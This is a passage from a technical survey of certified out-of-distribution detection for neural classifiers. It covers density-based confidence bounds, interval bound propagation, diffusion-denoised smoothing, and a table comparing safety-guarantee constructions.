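The last construction defines S as the set of inputs on which the classifier's confidence, meaning its highest class probability, exceeds a threshold such as 90%. With ordinary ReLU networks, this set extends infinitely far from the data. Along a straight line away from the origin, such a network eventually becomes linear, so the gap between two class scores usually grows without limit. If the gap grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence in a two-class problem is 99.3% at a distance of 10 and keeps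 rising.

Meinke and Hein's *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (2019) corrects this by building two density models into the classifier, one for familiar inputs and a broader one for the background. Where the background density dominates, the classifier falls back on equal probabilities for all classes. If it gives the two densities equal weight and there are M classes,

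*confidence ≤ 1/M + (1 − 1/M) · p_in / (p_in + p_out),*

where p_in is the density of familiar inputs at x and p_out the background density there. If both models are Gaussian and the background is wider, p_in/p_out tends to zero far from the data, so the confidence tends to 1/M. No property of the rest of the network can prevent this.

The distance at which the theorem starts to limit confidence depends on the two densities. Suppose there are ten classes, and in 100 dimensions the familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 1 and the background 2. At a distance of 15 from the centre, the confidence is at most about 10%. At 13.6 the limit is 55%, and at 10, where most familiar inputs lie, there is practically no limit. There is also practically no limit at the empty centre, where p_in exceeds p_out by a factor of 2^100. The theorem therefore removes the infinite part of the excess but not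 the part close to the data.

In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020), Bitterwolf and colleagues train a classifier to have low confidence on a collection of unfamiliar images and on everything in a small box around each one. To prove that confidence is low throughout a box, a program lets each pixel vary within an interval and calculates the possible range of each unit in turn. For example, if x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3, a unit that computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1 lies between 0.9 and 1.9. The ranges at the final layer give an upper limit on the confidence anywhere in the box.

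These intervals are often too wide, because the program treats each unit as varying independently. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, report that the existing method is hard to train and greatly reduces accuracy. Their classifier avoids that loss and, with a slight change to its architecture, also has provably limited confidence far from the data. They also broke two published defences by designing better attacks, which shows why a proof is preferable to surviving known attacks.

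Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, obtain certificates for any network without retraining it. Methods of this kind add Gaussian noise to the input many times, remove it with a diffusion model, and average the results. Averaging over noise limits how fast a score between 0 and 1 can change. If the average score at x is q and the noise has standard deviation σ, then anywhere within a distance r of x it is at most

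*Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ).*

With q = 10% and r = σ, the limit is 39%. Franco and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose images have 3,072 values each. They report that it improved detection by about 13% and 5% on average over earlier approaches.

The certified regions are small. For example, a radius of 0.25, on a scale where 1 is the full brightness range of one pixel value, is about one seventy-sixth of the average distance between two CIFAR-10 training images. A certificate for one picture of a snow-covered runway therefore does not extend to a picture of another snow-covered runway. The certificate also shows only that the detector's verdict is stable near the certified image, and a detector that wrongly accepts an image can be just as stable.

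None of these certificates bounds the error on the inputs the classifier accepts. They limit the excess in particular places, so they could support an error bound from another source but can't replace one.

The table compares the four constructions. Its input sizes are the largest in the experiments above.

| Definition of S | Main assumption | Form of guarantee | Largest input | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
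| Balls or ranges around training states | The estimated slopes and error limits are not too low | The system stays near its plan and avoids obstacles at every step | 19,200 pixel values, simulated, with S defined by ten numbers | Steep changes between samples, and conditions missing from the description of the environment |
| Density level set that a controller can stay in | The density and the dynamics are known | Some sequence of actions keeps the density above c for ever | 3 numbers, computed on a grid | Learned versions are weaker, and density does not bound error |
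| All outputs of a generator | The camera's images are among the outputs | The aircraft stays on the runway for every sequence of generated images | 128 pixels, simulated | No proof that the generator covers real images |
| Inputs with high confidence | The background model is broader than the data, or engineers have examples of unfamiliar inputs | Confidence is low far from the data, or close to given inputs | 3,072 pixel values | Other unfamiliar inputs, and errors on accepted ones |
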